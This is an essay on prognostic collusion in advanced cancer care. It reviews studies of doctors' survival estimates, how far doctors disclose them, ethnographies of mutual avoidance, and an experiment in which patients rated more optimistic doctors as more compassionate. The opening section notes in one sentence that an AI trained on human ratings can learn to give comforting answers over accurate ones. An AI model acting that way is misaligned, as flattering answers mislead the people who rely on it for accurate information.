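# Prognostic collusion, patients' preference for optimistic doctors, and the parallel with AI trained on human ratings

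## What doctors estimate and say, and what patients want to know

A prognosis is the expected course of an illness, including how long the patient is likely to live. In advanced cancer, which has spread or returned and which doctors usually cannot cure, doctors and patients often avoid discussing the prognosis without ever agreeing to avoid it. Researchers call this collusion, and ethnographers in a Dutch hospital traced how it develops. In an experiment, patients rated a doctor who gave a more hopeful message as more compassionate. Similarly, an AI system trained on human ratings can learn to give comforting answers instead of accurate ones. How similar the two cases are depends partly on what doctors know, what they say and what patients ask to hear.

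Treatment usually continues after a cure is no longer possible. Doctors give palliative chemotherapy to prolong life or ease symptoms. They usually express its likely benefit, like the prognosis, as a median survival, the time by which half of a group of patients have died. If the median is twelve months, half of the group lived longer than a year, some perhaps much longer, but a patient cannot tell from the median which half she is in.

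In an invented case, Mrs Doyle is sixty-four and has lung cancer that has spread to her liver. Her oncologist, Dr Lind, thinks she will live about ten months. He tells her that the liver tumours have grown, that chemotherapy shrinks them in about one patient in three, and that she could start on Monday. She asks whether she will lose her hair, and he answers kindly and at length. Neither mentions how long she might live. At home she tells her husband that she has a one in three chance of getting rid of the cancer, and by the weekend she is making plans for the summer after next.

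Four steps separate Dr Lind's ten months from that summer: his private estimate, what he says, what she hears and what she comes to believe. *Some Elements of Prognosis in Terminal Cancer* calls the doctor's two steps "foreseeing" (making the silent estimate) and "foretelling" (telling the patient). Optimism can enter at any step, and it matters where, because a doctor who frankly reports a mistaken estimate still misleads the patient.

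### The private estimate

Doctors overestimate how long patients will live even when they are not talking to the patient. In *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Christakis and Lamont (2000) followed people entering five outpatient hospice programmes (services that care for the dying) in Chicago in 1996. They telephoned each referring doctor, asked how long the patient had to live, and later compared the answer with the date of death. They had usable estimates from 343 doctors for 468 patients, most of whom had cancer. Half of the patients died within 24 days. Counting an estimate as accurate if actual survival was within a third of it, 20% were accurate, 63% were too long and 17% were too short. Even when survival could be anywhere from half to double the predicted time, only 34% were accurate.

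The fivefold overestimate that people usually quote from this study is the mean, over all patients, of predicted survival divided by actual survival (5.3). If a doctor predicts a month and the patient dies in two days, the ratio is fifteen, so early deaths can raise the mean sharply. The average overestimate was 795% among patients who died within thirty days and 71% among the few who lived beyond six months. The error is roughly threefold when measured by the medians, which *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* lists for the same study as 77 days predicted and 24 days lived.

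Christakis and Lamont also found that doctors erred more often the longer they had known the patient. They report that each further year of acquaintance raised by 12% the odds that a doctor's estimate was too short. A journalist, in KFF Health News' *How Long Have I Got, Doc?*, took the link between acquaintance and error as a sign that emotional bonds cloud a doctor's thinking. Perhaps they do, but the 12% figure suggests that longer acquaintance made doctors more pessimistic, not more optimistic.

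Their patients were also very close to death, and results elsewhere vary a good deal. In the systematic review, the median prediction was too long in thirteen comparisons and too short in five. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* covered 1,833 patients newly referred to palliative care. Doctors and nurses agreed on a forecast of days, weeks, or months and more, and they were right 61.9% of the time. For *Disarming the guarded prognosis* (2005), Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues asked oncologists for a range instead. For each of 102 newly referred people with incurable cancer, the oncologists estimated how long the longest-living 10%, 50% and 90% of similar patients would live, which gives a best case, a middle and a worst case. Median survival was 12 months, and the ranges held up well, since about one patient in ten died sooner than the worst case, as expected. Oncologists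 seem to know the spread of outcomes better than they know where in it a given patient will fall. If so, "ten months" is a poor summary of what Dr Lind knows.

### What the doctor says

*Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life* (Lamont and Christakis, 2001) compared doctors' survival estimates with what they would tell patients, using the cancer patients from the same hospices. The researchers asked each doctor for a best estimate of how long the patient would live and then, twenty questions and about two minutes later, what the doctor would say if the patient or family insisted on a figure. Doctors gave an estimate for 300 patients. They would have given the same figure for 37% of them, no figure for 22.7%, and a different figure for 40.3%. The different figure was longer than the estimate in 85 cases and shorter in 36.

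According to a widely repeated finding, doctors would be frank only 37% of the time. The remaining cases cover several kinds of behaviour, including giving a deliberately optimistic figure, which doctors would do for 28% of all patients. The median private estimate was 75 days, the median figure doctors would have given was 90 days, and median actual survival was 26 days, so most of the gap between 26 and 90 was honest error. Doctors were less frank when the prognosis was worse. Their private estimates averaged 81 days for patients who would have received an optimistic figure and 92 days for those who would have received none, against 117 days for those who would have received the true estimate. Doctors who were less than half confident in their estimate also had over four times the odds of withholding it rather than sharing it. As Lamont and Christakis acknowledge, the doctors were describing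 over the telephone how they would answer an imagined request, and a few may have forgotten their earlier answer.

Doctors are much more willing to tell patients that they will die than to tell them when. In a survey of about 700 American oncologists, summarised in Pallimed's *Oncologists' prognostic disclosures* (2008), 98% said they tell terminally ill patients that the disease will kill them, but only about half said they usually estimate how long the patient has. The rest wait until the patient asks or confirms wanting to know. Australian researchers found a similar pattern in first consultations with incurable patients. According to *Cancer Patient Preferences for Communication of Prognosis in the Metastatic Setting* (Hagerty, Butow and colleagues, 2004), which cites that study, 75% of the patients heard that their cancer was incurable, 58% heard something about life expectancy and 35%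 heard a numerical estimate.

Hancock, Clayton and colleagues (2007), in *Truth-telling in discussing prognosis in advanced life-limiting illnesses*, reviewed 46 studies and found that most health professionals believed in telling patients the truth, but in practice many avoided the topic or withheld information. The professionals' reasons included lack of training, lack of time, uncertainty, requests from the family and fear of destroying hope. In one of the studies, most doctors thought that the vast majority of patients want to know, but fewer than a third tried to find out what their own patients knew or wanted.

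Julia Smith, a doctor, described one such case in a commentary printed with the Chicago study. She was treating a woman with metastatic breast cancer whose stomach had begun to bleed. Smith mistakenly expected the bleeding to stop, and she chose not to bring up resuscitation because she didn't want to frighten the woman. That night the woman went into shock and ended up in intensive care on a breathing tube, and her husband was devastated and angry.

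### What the patient hears and believes

A real patient made a mistake like Mrs Doyle's. KFF Health News describes a 66-year-old woman with terminal liver cancer whose doctor said her tumour had a 25% chance of "responding" to chemotherapy. She took this to mean a 25% chance of cure, but in oncology a response means that the tumour shrinks, which may not prolong life. Levin warns in *Discussing Cancer Prognosis* that patients often misread survival estimates too, treating a single figure such as one year as if it were a date.

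Paiva, Teixeira and colleagues (2022) made a more systematic comparison in a Brazilian study, *Anticancer Treatment Goals and Prognostic Misperceptions among Advanced Cancer Outpatients*. They interviewed 90 patients with incurable cancer and their 28 oncologists right after a visit at which the disease had progressed or the patient had declined. The oncologists said they had told 34 patients that the main goal of treatment was to relieve symptoms, but no patient named that goal. Thirteen patients named cure, which no oncologist reported offering. Without recordings of the visits, we can't tell whether the doctors were vaguer than they remember or the patients missed plain words, and these problems would need quite different remedies.

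Patients who hear a prognosis correctly do not necessarily believe it either. In a 2016 study reported by KFF Health News, more than 70% of patients based their expected survival on personal beliefs and 18% on information from their doctor. Belief is also hard to measure. *Incurable but not hopeless*, published in the limbic by researchers who had pooled 52 studies of prognostic awareness (the patient's own understanding of the prognosis), cautions that an answer about cure may express hope rather than belief. In Paiva's sample, 73% put their chance of cure above one half, but it is unclear how many would have based a decision on that estimate.

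### What patients want to know

Most patients say they want the truth. Hagerty, Butow and colleagues (2005), in *Communicating With Realism and Hope*, surveyed 126 Australians who had learned six weeks to six months earlier that they had incurable metastatic cancer. Nearly all (98%) wanted their doctor to be realistic, to let them ask questions and to treat them as individuals. Most thought that an offer of the most up-to-date treatment gives hope (90%), and that a nervous doctor (91%) or one who uses euphemisms (82%) does not. It is easy to agree that a doctor should be realistic, and patients were more divided on the more specific questions in an earlier paper by Hagerty and colleagues, evidently from the same survey. Of the patients, 81% wanted to know the average survival and 85% the longest survival with treatment, but only 65% wanted to know the chance of living one year. While 59%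 wanted to discuss expected survival when metastases were first discussed, 53% wanted the specialist simply to tell them, and most of the others wanted the doctor to check first or wait until they asked.

In the Brazilian study by Paiva and colleagues, 87.6% of patients wanted their oncologist to inform them about their prognosis, but only 35.2% said they had received such information at that day's visit. These figures tend to overstate the gap, because the study excluded patients who had made plain that they did not want to talk about prognosis, and some patients may have had the conversation at an earlier visit. A gap surely remains, though. When asked how they would like to hear their prognosis, 37.1% wanted realism, 44.9% wanted realism with an effort to keep up their hope, and 16.9% wanted the doctor to focus only on hope. Nearly two-thirds therefore wanted the doctor to support their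 hope, with or without realism.

Work from 2026 shows less discontent and a stronger wish for limits. In *Feasibility of Patient- and Caregiver-Reported Outcome Measures in Incurable Cancer*, 83.3% of 72 patients felt they had about the right amount of information on their prognosis, 13.9% wanted more and 2.8% wanted less. The sample is small, and patients who are content with the amount of information may not have understood it. Many women with metastatic breast cancer who took part in developing *An Information Tool Incorporating Real-World Outcome Data* were reluctant to see survival statistics, either because averages might not apply to them or because, as one put it, "I do not want to think I only have a year left". By contrast, a patient in *Medical information and decision-making in palliative cancer* would refuse chemotherapy unless it had an 80% chance of working. Even if a high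 percentage of patients favour disclosure, Dr Lind would have to ask each patient what they want to know.

### Newer treatments and a wider range of survival

Over the past decade or so, new drugs have changed the prognoses that doctors have to disclose. Immunotherapy helps the patient's immune system attack the tumour, and targeted drugs block a particular molecular change that drives its growth. *Living in the twilight zone*, a study of long-term responders, reports that median survival in advanced melanoma used to be less than a year, but 46% of patients on a combination of two immunotherapies were alive after six and a half years. It also reports that one immunotherapy raised five-year survival in advanced lung cancer from about 6% to 25%.

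A median describes such a group badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25 of 100 patients respond for many years and that the other 75 die at a rate that halves their number every ten months. The number alive after *t* months is 25 + 75 × 2^(−*t*/10), which falls to 50 at about sixteen months. That is the median, but 50 of the 75 die before it and the 25 live far beyond it. LeBlanc, Temel and Helft (2018) point out in *How Much Time Do I Have?* that clinicians lack tools to predict who will respond exceptionally well.

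False optimism, meaning a belief about recovery much more hopeful than the doctor's own estimate, was fairly easy to recognise when doctors expected patients to live for months with no prospect of cure. It is harder to recognise when the estimate includes a chance of much longer survival. *Curability of metastatic cancer* (Subramaniam, Bui and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 126 oncologists, mostly in Australia and New Zealand, and 82% thought that patients with metastatic cancer can be cured. Their median estimate of the chance was 32% for melanoma, 13% for lung cancer and 2% for cancer of the oesophagus. A melanoma patient who tells a researcher that her disease is curable is therefore not clearly wrong, although many studies of prognostic awareness would have scored her as wrong. If she thinks cure is nearly certain, she is wrong about the odds, but a yes-or-no question will not reveal that.

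When doctors withhold information, it is usually bad news, but in the same survey many oncologists withheld good news. With immunotherapy, 83% thought cure was a realistic possibility, but only 44% said they tell patients so. Doctors have reason to be cautious, because metastatic cancer has no accepted definition of cure. The flat tail of a survival curve, which looks like a group of cured patients, may also only reflect follow-up that is still too short. The percentages are rough because the respondents were volunteers recruited through professional networks and social media, but the gap between the two figures is wide.

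A cautious prognosis can also weaken a patient's trust in the doctor. Wahab, Joshua and colleagues (2024), in *Psychological impact of exceptional response in people with advanced cancer*, interviewed twenty people who had lived at least three times as long as expected. They note that an early prognosis that later proves wrong may undermine confidence in the whole team, but that for the majority, who do not respond, the early prognosis is accurate or still too hopeful. Doctors who prepare every patient for the likely course will therefore be wrong about a few, but emphasizing the exceptional cases to everyone would mislead most patients. Giving a range with probabilities partly avoids this problem, and 68% of Subramaniam's respondents said they prefer to answer patients starting immunotherapy this way.

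But uncertainty can also be a convenient excuse for not giving a prognosis. In a consultation recorded for *Communication about Prognosis during Patient-Initiated Second Opinion Consultations in Advanced Cancer Care*, an oncologist told a 41-year-old woman with melanoma that doctors are not good at estimating life expectancy, and that the oncologist therefore never offers estimates. The evidence largely supports the first claim, but that doesn't justify never offering estimates, since an oncologist who cannot name a month may still know a best case and a worst case. The patient may not be able to tell whether a doctor has no idea or would rather not say.

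## How doctors and patients come to avoid the prognosis together

When an oncologist says that nobody can predict survival, a questionnaire can hardly show whether the oncologist is withholding an estimate or why the patient does not press for one. Researchers need to observe the consultations, preferably over months, because a patient who understood her prognosis in March may be talking about a cure in June.

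*Collusion in doctor-patient communication about imminent death* (Anne-Mei The, Hak and colleagues, 2000) is an ethnographic study of 35 patients with small cell lung cancer at a university hospital in the Netherlands. Over four years, the researchers followed these patients on the lung ward and in the outpatient clinic, watching and listening during ordinary care. This cancer grows fast. Chemotherapy usually shrinks it quickly, sometimes until nothing shows on an x-ray, but in most patients it comes back.

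### From diagnosis to relapse on a Dutch lung ward

The study began when the researchers noticed on the ward that virtually all the patients were much more hopeful than their doctors after the first course of chemotherapy. The and colleagues report that it was not unusual for a patient to tell friends and relatives that the doctor had said they were cured, when these patients had two years to live at most. That limit was a little too strict. One of the letters that the BMJ, which published the study, printed in reply in 2001 pointed out that 12.2% of patients with limited-stage disease (cancer still on one side of the chest) live for five years. A patient with limited-stage disease who hopes for a cure is therefore not being absurd, but she is very probably wrong. Another reply, *Knowing is not always best* (Ball, 2001), questioned whether patients usually do best to know everything.

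This optimism usually grew during the first chemotherapy, and the researchers attribute it to how doctors' and patients' behaviour fitted together. The doctors were activist, concentrating on what they could still do against the tumour. The patients concentrated on what the researchers call the treatment calendar, the sequence of chemotherapy courses, tests and check-ups that fills the months after diagnosis. A doctor and a patient can discuss the calendar truthfully and without much distress, as in Mrs Doyle's question about her hair and Dr Lind's long answer. Such talk can take up a whole consultation, leaving the prognosis unmentioned even though no one has refused to discuss it.

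Patients also fitted the treatment calendar into a familiar story, the "recovery plot", in which a person falls ill, goes through a hard treatment and gets better. Chemotherapy suits this story because it is hard and it ends. When the last course is finished and the x-ray is clear, the doctor may say only that the tumour is no longer visible, which is true, and the patient takes this to mean that they have recovered.

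Optimism was most common at this point, when the x-ray was clear. The patients could have known their prognosis, but the calendar and the plot gave them a way not to acknowledge it, so the Dutch researchers do not describe them as simply deceived. They do not describe the doctors as simply evasive either, because doctors were torn about pronouncing a "death sentence", as they put it, and patients were torn about hearing one. Two people who feel this way will both accept a reason to leave the subject until next time. This may be why the researchers doubted that doctors and patients could solve the problem alone, and suggested bringing in an outsider they called a "treatment broker".

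Chaturvedi, Loiselle and Chandra (2009), in *Communication with Relatives and Collusion in Palliative Care*, retell the Dutch findings and stress how hard patients and families worked to make the treatment feel like a cure, even when the doctor wanted to speak plainly. Patients, relatives and doctors all had doubts at times, but kept quiet about them to avoid shaking the others' confidence. Each may therefore have heard only confidence from the others.

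The optimism tended to vanish when the tumour came back, though it could return in a weaker form during further chemotherapy. The patients gradually learned the truth, partly from their own physical decline and partly from meeting others with the same disease who were further along and dying. This is a poor way to learn a prognosis because the knowledge comes late, when patients may be too ill to travel or put their affairs in order, and nobody is there to explain how closely the other patients' cases resemble their own.

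Relatives often regretted the silence afterwards. According to Chaturvedi and colleagues, the optimism seemed to help families early in the illness but hurt them later, when they found that it had left them no time to say goodbye or make arrangements. Bereaved people usually wish they had said something more, and researchers cannot know how families that kept silent would have felt after a frank talk. Still, the regret about goodbyes is specific, and a frank talk could have prevented it.

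The Dutch ward is an extreme case. Few cancers respond to chemotherapy as dramatically as small cell lung cancer, so few patients elsewhere have such good reason to think they have recovered. An ethnography of 35 people at one hospital can show how avoidance comes about but not how common it is. The ethnographers also decided which remarks belonged to the recovery plot, and another observer might have sorted them differently.

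### Why patients believed the x-ray

The clear x-ray was genuine. The, Hak and colleagues (2003), in *Radiographic images and the emergence of optimism about recovery*, asked why it persuaded patients so thoroughly, evidently drawing on the same 35 people. The paper's explanation is that at diagnosis, patients felt unwell but not nearly ill enough to expect incurable cancer, and seeing the tumour on the x-ray convinced them. During chemotherapy they felt much worse, but the doctor said the treatment was working and the x-ray showed a much smaller tumour. By then they had learned to distrust their own sensations and rely on the picture.

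This lesson was sensible at first, since the doctor had been right both times. An x-ray cannot show very small clusters of cancer cells, however, or what the cancer will do next year. A clear x-ray is good evidence that chemotherapy has worked for now, but patients treated it as evidence that they had recovered. Those who had got used to discounting what they felt may also have been slower to notice the relapse.

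Test results can also keep a patient aware of the prognosis, if they track the disease itself. Hoff and Hermerén (2008), in *Information from physicians and retention of information by patients*, held 88 interviews with twelve patients at a Swedish hospital between 2002 and 2005. Seven had leukaemia or myeloma, cancers of the blood and bone marrow, and five had inoperable lung cancer. The interviews ran from diagnosis until cure or death, or for two years at most. At the start, all twelve said their doctors had told them openly about the diagnosis, the treatment and the prognosis. Soon after treatment began, four of the five with lung cancer suddenly improved, and death seemed much further away. After that, only one of the four mentioned that the disease was incurable, and only once.

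The difference between the cancers appeared when the disease returned. In leukaemia, a blood count raised the suspicion of relapse, a bone marrow test confirmed it, and the patient heard the result. One woman had followed her blood values so closely that when they changed a second time she understood that she was dying, although her doctor never ordered the confirming test. In lung cancer, the relapse looked like something else, such as a blood clot, a feverish cold or another bout of pneumonia. Doctors tested for these complaints and reported every result, and the patients gradually lost sight of the cancer. The groups had only five and seven patients, so this contrast is only suggestive, but it fits what happened on the Dutch ward.

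The Swedish doctors gave their patients plenty of information. Three patients complained of getting too much, and one of them said she couldn't keep it all in her head. Yet when interviewers asked whether they had talked with the doctor about approaching death, only one patient said yes, and another had the conversation later, after asking again. The rest kept receiving accurate results without discussing where those results were leading, much as the Dutch patients had their treatment calendar. The patients also avoided the subject. They attributed their tiredness to a week of visitors or to work on a new garage, and one explained that the doctors were sweet and she didn't want to add to their burden.

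### What recordings of consultations add

Hoff and Hermerén relied on what patients remembered and chose to say. Recordings avoid that problem, though they usually cover only one visit. Audrey, Abel and colleagues (2008), in *What oncologists tell patients about survival benefits of palliative chemotherapy*, recorded 37 consultations in south-west England in which nine oncologists discussed palliative chemotherapy with patients who had advanced lung, pancreatic or bowel cancer. According to British guidelines of the time, the treatment might add up to two months to median survival in these patients' type of lung cancer, about two months in pancreatic cancer, and more in bowel cancer.

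In every consultation the oncologist said early on that the cancer could not be cured. (The researchers had set aside two other recordings in which cure came up as a possibility, so the unanimity is partly their doing.) The oncologists went on to name the drugs and describe the regimen and its side effects. They were much less clear about how much longer the patient might live because of it:

| What the oncologist said about extra survival | Example | Consultations | Patients who accepted chemotherapy |
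|---|---|---|---|
| A number | "about four weeks" | 6 | 3 |
| A rough timescale | "a few months extra" | 5 | 5 |
| Something vague | "buy you some time" | 18 | 14 |
| Nothing | none | 8 | 1 |

Of the 23 patients who accepted chemotherapy, 15 did so after hearing something vague or nothing about the time they might gain. The oncologists assured patients that signing the consent form did not commit them, but nobody who signed it at that visit later refused the treatment. Individual oncologists were inconsistent from one patient to the next, so a few vague doctors cannot explain the vagueness. One oncologist gave a number to three patients, spoke vaguely to two and did not mention the subject to one.

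Survival figures tended to come up when someone in the consultation had a use for them. One oncologist told a patient who was too ill for chemotherapy that it would prolong life by only about four weeks even if it worked, which made clear that the patient was not missing much. Another patient dreaded ending up back in hospital and asked "off the record" whether treatment would do him any good. His wife reminded him that he had promised to fight, and talking about likely survival helped him justify refusing. In a third consultation, a son asked what the best result would be, was told two to three months, and apologised to his distressed mother for having had to ask. The patient said he would have asked the question himself. He accepted the treatment, so knowing the figure does not always lead people to refuse. He died two months later. When oncologist and patient both leaned towards treatment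 from the start, neither had much need for a number. This reading rests on a few conversations, and Audrey and colleagues found no clear pattern by treatment decision in such a small group.

In the English recordings it is often hard to tell whether patients who heard nothing about their prognosis wanted to hear more. Some patients clearly do. *Communication about Prognosis during Patient-Initiated Second Opinion Consultations in Advanced Cancer Care* analyses 60 recordings, from two Dutch referral centres, of patients who had asked to see another oncologist. Prognosis came up directly in 46 of them, and the patient or a companion frequently raised it, often cautiously or only by hinting. The companion of a 53-year-old woman with breast cancer said that they hoped to go on like this for 40 or 50 years, but that they couldn't know. The oncologist responded by asking what the woman did apart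 from work. Another companion told the oncologist that he or she was being very reserved about time, and asked for some kind of indication.

The patient's side gave the doctor an opening to discuss the prognosis and the doctor did not take it, so the avoidance was not shared. People who seek a second opinion may be unusually keen to know, so the recordings probably show more asking than an ordinary clinic would. But they suggest how avoidance might become mutual. A patient who hints at her prognosis and is asked about her hobbies may not hint again, and an observer who saw only the next visit would see a patient who does not ask.

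When the consulting oncologists did give a figure, they tended to steer the patient towards the hopeful end of the range. One told a woman with breast cancer that median survival was two to three years but that some women were alive after fifteen, and advised her to hold on to the exceptions. No oncologist in the sample mentioned only the worst case. The oncologists were also cautious because patients might hold them to a figure, and one complained that any period a doctor mentions takes on a life of its own.

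Doctors and patients may settle very early on what they will talk about. In *Collusion in the Clinic*, Tate and Stivers (2026) used conversation analysis, a close study of how people respond to each other in recorded talk, to examine 23 American oncology visits at the beginning of treatment. They found that doctors, patients and families all spoke as if the patient had a moral responsibility to extend life as far as possible through aggressive treatment, despite side effects, risks and a great deal of time. They were cooperating over whether to treat, which is a broader matter than the prognosis, and some of these patients may well have had a chance of cure. Later, the same sense of duty could make the prognosis hard to raise, because a patient who asks whether treatment is worth it may seem to be giving up. The wife in Audrey's recordings who reminded her husband of his promise to fight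 was appealing to this duty.

In *Invoking death*, a study of 90 filmed visits, Tate found that oncologists did bring up death when a patient hesitated about treatment, and used it to press for treatment. Oncologists apparently find it easier to mention death as something treatment will hold off than as something that will happen despite treatment.

### What counts as collusion, and two other uses of the word

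"Collusion" has several meanings in medicine. In *Focus on the blind spots of clinician-patient interactions*, Deliyanidis, Stiefel and colleagues (2024) reviewed 80 publications on collusion in medical care, only 20 of them empirical. Some did not define the word. Most used it to mean a secret agreement to withhold medical information, usually a prognosis. Others meant an implicit agreement between doctor and patient to avoid a sensitive topic, and a few meant an unconscious bond between them. The reviewers conclude that in all these situations, people are avoiding something because it causes anxiety or other painful feelings.

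On the Dutch ward nobody made an agreement, secret or otherwise, so a definition has to allow for cooperation that nobody has put into words. A doctor and a patient collude about the prognosis if four conditions hold:

- the doctor knows something important about the prognosis that the patient does not know or does not acknowledge;
- both of them pass over chances to talk about it;
- the avoidance of each makes it easier for the other to avoid it;
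- neither says openly that they are leaving it out.

In prognostic collusion, doctor and patient both avoid the prognosis without openly agreeing to. If only one of them avoids it, either the doctor is withholding information or the patient is refusing to take it in. If they agree openly to leave the subject alone, either of them can revoke that agreement. Collusion does not require that anyone intend to deceive, and the definition leaves open whether it is wrong. The oncologist Paul Helft has defended one form of it as "necessary".

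In much of the literature, especially work from India, collusion means that relatives ask staff to keep the truth from the patient. BMJ's *Collusion, illusion, or delusion?* (2016) describes a study in a Tamil Nadu palliative care clinic by Jeba and colleagues, who counted a consultation as collusive if staff withheld information from the patient mainly because the family had asked them to. The practice is common. Chaturvedi and colleagues write that nearly half of the patients who seek cancer treatment in India are unaware of their diagnosis or treatment. *Communication in cancer care*, an overview, cites a study in which husbands or other relatives had concealed the diagnosis from two-thirds of women with cervical cancer, although most patients prefer to know. Towards the end of life, relatives were still concealing it from only about 15% of the women.

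Chaturvedi and colleagues emphasise that relatives who ask for this usually do so out of love, because they cannot bear to upset someone who is already ill. It also suits the doctor. In an experiment they cite, medical students found it much less stressful to conceal a terminal diagnosis than to disclose it. Unlike on the Dutch ward, the relatives and doctor make this arrangement explicitly, and the patient has no part in it. The two arrangements can overlap, however, because patients are often well aware of how ill they are, as Chaturvedi and colleagues note, and a patient who knows and keeps quiet to spare her family is also taking part.

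Psychotherapists use the word "collusion" for an unconscious bond between two people. The psychoanalyst Henry Dicks introduced it to describe couples in which each partner's behaviour made sense only in light of the relationship. In the working definition of Deliyanidis and colleagues, people collude when they share an unresolved and unconscious issue, such as loss or control, and each avoids facing it by acting it out with the other. In one of their examples, a patient asks for assisted suicide because of an intense fear of separation, and the oncologist, who has the same fear, harshly rejects the request instead of asking about the reasons for it. Nobody in this example withholds a prognosis. Dr Lind might also pass over Mrs Doyle's prognosis without colluding in this sense, simply because the clinic is running late and the conversation would be unpleasant.

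Deliyanidis and colleagues, most of whom are psychiatrists who also supervise other doctors, think that unconscious motives play a larger part in medical collusion than the medical literature recognises. They may be right about some cases, but checking would require working through the doctor's own history with him, as they do in supervision, and a recording is not enough for that. Their claim that people are aware of collusion to different degrees is easier to accept. A doctor may sense that he is behaving unusually with a patient and still not know why. This fits the Dutch doctors, who both wanted to tell patients the prognosis and did not want to.

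### Cases at the edge of the definition

Suppose Mrs Doyle had told Dr Lind when she arrived that she did not want to hear how long she had to live. If he then said nothing about it, they would be avoiding the prognosis together but not colluding, because she had told him what she wanted. But she may have meant only that she did not want a number, and would still want to know that chemotherapy could not cure her. She may also change her mind when the cancer grows. If he never checks again and she waits for him to bring it up, their silence becomes collusion under the definition.

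Patients' wishes are often less explicit than that. One of the Swedish patients did not follow her test results because she supposed the doctors would tell her anything she should know. Her doctors could easily have taken her lack of questions as a wish not to know, while she took their silence to mean there was no bad news. Hoff and Hermerén count her attitude as a kind of collusion, and it would meet the definition if the doctors did have bad news they were not telling her. A patient who refuses treatment can also seem to be refusing information. In one of Audrey's recordings, the patient ruled out chemotherapy from the outset and the oncologist simply accepted this. The researchers list such refusals among the barriers to discussing survival, although a patient who turns down treatment may still want to know how long she has without it.

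A doctor who is vague because the outcome is uncertain may not be colluding either, since nobody can withhold an estimate they don't have. One Dutch oncologist told a man with kidney cancer that neither the referring hospital nor this one had a crystal ball. But a doctor who is unsure when a patient will die may be sure of other things, so the definition has to apply to each piece of information separately. Another oncologist in the same recordings told a 57-year-old woman with breast cancer that nobody would be talking about years, and that the oncologist did not know enough to say more. This doctor seems to have disclosed everything he or she knew. A man with stomach cancer, who had asked for some indication of time, heard that his life expectancy could be long with the current treatment and might be shorter if the chemotherapy did not work. This barely answered him, but because he had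 asked, any avoidance was the doctor's alone.

Uncertainty leads to collusion when both doctor and patient find it convenient. A Swedish man with lung cancer said he did not ask about his death because the doctors "can't really tell", and later that the doctor did not have his timetable. Neither doctor nor patient raises the subject, because nobody knows when the patient will die. That is true, but it lets them avoid discussing that the disease will probably kill him.

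The third difficult case is a doctor who told the truth once to a patient who did not take it in. All the Swedish patients said at the beginning that they had learned their prognosis. Yet one man with lung cancer said he was all right three days before he died, and talked about his seventieth birthday, three months away. A woman with lung cancer said two weeks before her death that she would soon be better. Hoff and Hermerén classify both as informed but not aware. Their doctors had evidently not colluded when they gave the diagnosis, so whether they colluded at all depends on the later visits. If a doctor hears a patient make plans for next year, realises that she has misunderstood and turns with relief to the date of the next scan, the two of them are colluding from then on, however frank the first conversation was. If the doctor explains again and the patient still expects to recover,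 she is avoiding the prognosis on her own. If he wrongly assumes that she understood, he has made a mistake that he could have discovered by asking her.

Some of these patients may also have understood what they were told. In the interview about his birthday, the man mentioned for the first time that the cancer had spread in his body. A woman with leukaemia seemed to know little about how dangerous it was until the interviewer asked whether she knew anyone else who had had it. She knew two people, and both had died. People can know that they are dying and prefer to talk about a birthday, so a doctor who goes along with this may be supporting a patient who already knows or leaving a patient uninformed. The doctor has to ask what the patient understands to find out which.

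## Optimistic messages and ratings of a doctor's compassion

Asking a patient what she understands can lead to bad news, and a doctor may fear that giving it will make him seem unkind. Eduardo Bruera, who works in palliative care at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, explained in Bangor Daily News' *Doctors with bad news seen as less compassionate* (2015) that until recently doctors and researchers had believed an empathetic tone was enough to make a doctor giving bad news seem sincere. His group tested whether the news itself affects how patients see the doctor.

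In *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion* (2015), Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues ran a video-vignette experiment, in which patients watched and rated scripted consultations that differed in how hopeful the doctor's message was. They reported that patients found the doctor with the more hopeful message more compassionate, though both doctors were equally empathetic.

### The videos and the viewing orders

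The participants were 100 people with advanced cancer who attended the centre's supportive care clinic between May 2013 and March 2014. Their median age was 57, and most had already had chemotherapy. About half of the eligible patients took part. The researchers told participants that the videos did not reflect their own condition, and asked any relatives to leave the room or keep quiet.

Each video lasted about four minutes and showed a doctor talking to the same patient, played by an actress. The patient had advanced cancer, had already received several lines of chemotherapy and was too weak to be a good candidate for more. In the less optimistic video, the doctor told her explicitly that there were no further treatment options. In the more optimistic one, he spoke vaguely about possible future treatments and said she might be able to have more if she grew stronger.

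The researchers tried to keep everything else the same. Both scripts contained five empathic statements. Two actors, both white middle-aged men of similar appearance, each recorded both scripts with the same posture and gestures. Three of the researchers watched the recordings without sound to compare the body language and listened without the picture to compare the voices. Tanco and colleagues acknowledge that trained coders of emotional expression would have been better judges. However, the patients' scores for the two actors did not differ significantly, so one actor's charm probably doesn't explain the result.

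Every patient watched both messages on video, each delivered by a different actor. The researchers randomly assigned 25 patients to each of the four combinations of message order and actor. Patients rated the doctor after each video and at the end chose the doctor they preferred. Neither the patients nor the actors knew the hypothesis.

### The compassion scale and the scores

The Physician Compassion Questionnaire consists of five ratings from 1 to 10, each between two opposite descriptions: warm or cold, pleasant or unpleasant, compassionate or distant, sensitive or insensitive, caring or uncaring. The ratings are added up, and a lower total means that the doctor seemed more compassionate. Tanco and colleagues give the range as 0 to 50, but five ratings of at least 1 add up to at least 5, so the best possible score was probably 5. Patients who rated a doctor as warm also tended to rate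 him as sensitive, caring and so on (Cronbach's alpha was 0.92, where 1 is the maximum). The researchers take this consistency as a sign that the scale measures a single concept, but that concept could equally be a general liking for the doctor, since people who like someone tend to rate him well on everything.

The table gives the median scores:

| | Seen first | Seen second | Both viewings together |
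|---|---|---|---|
| More optimistic doctor | 19 | 10 | 15 |
| Less optimistic doctor | 26 | 17 | 23 |

The simplest comparison uses only the first video, because at that point patients had nothing to compare the doctor with. The 50 patients who began with the hopeful doctor gave him a median of 19, and the 50 who began with the frank doctor gave him 26. The means differed by 6.9 points, just over half a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, which they did only roughly, a randomly chosen patient from the hopeful doctor's group would have given a better (lower) score than one from the frank doctor's group about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups' scores did not differ. The effect is therefore moderate. The frank doctor's median of 26 is near the middle of the scale, so patients did not on the whole think him callous.

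The crossover comparison, which uses both ratings from every patient, gave medians of 15 and 23. It is more precise because a patient who rates everyone generously or harshly affects both doctors' scores equally.

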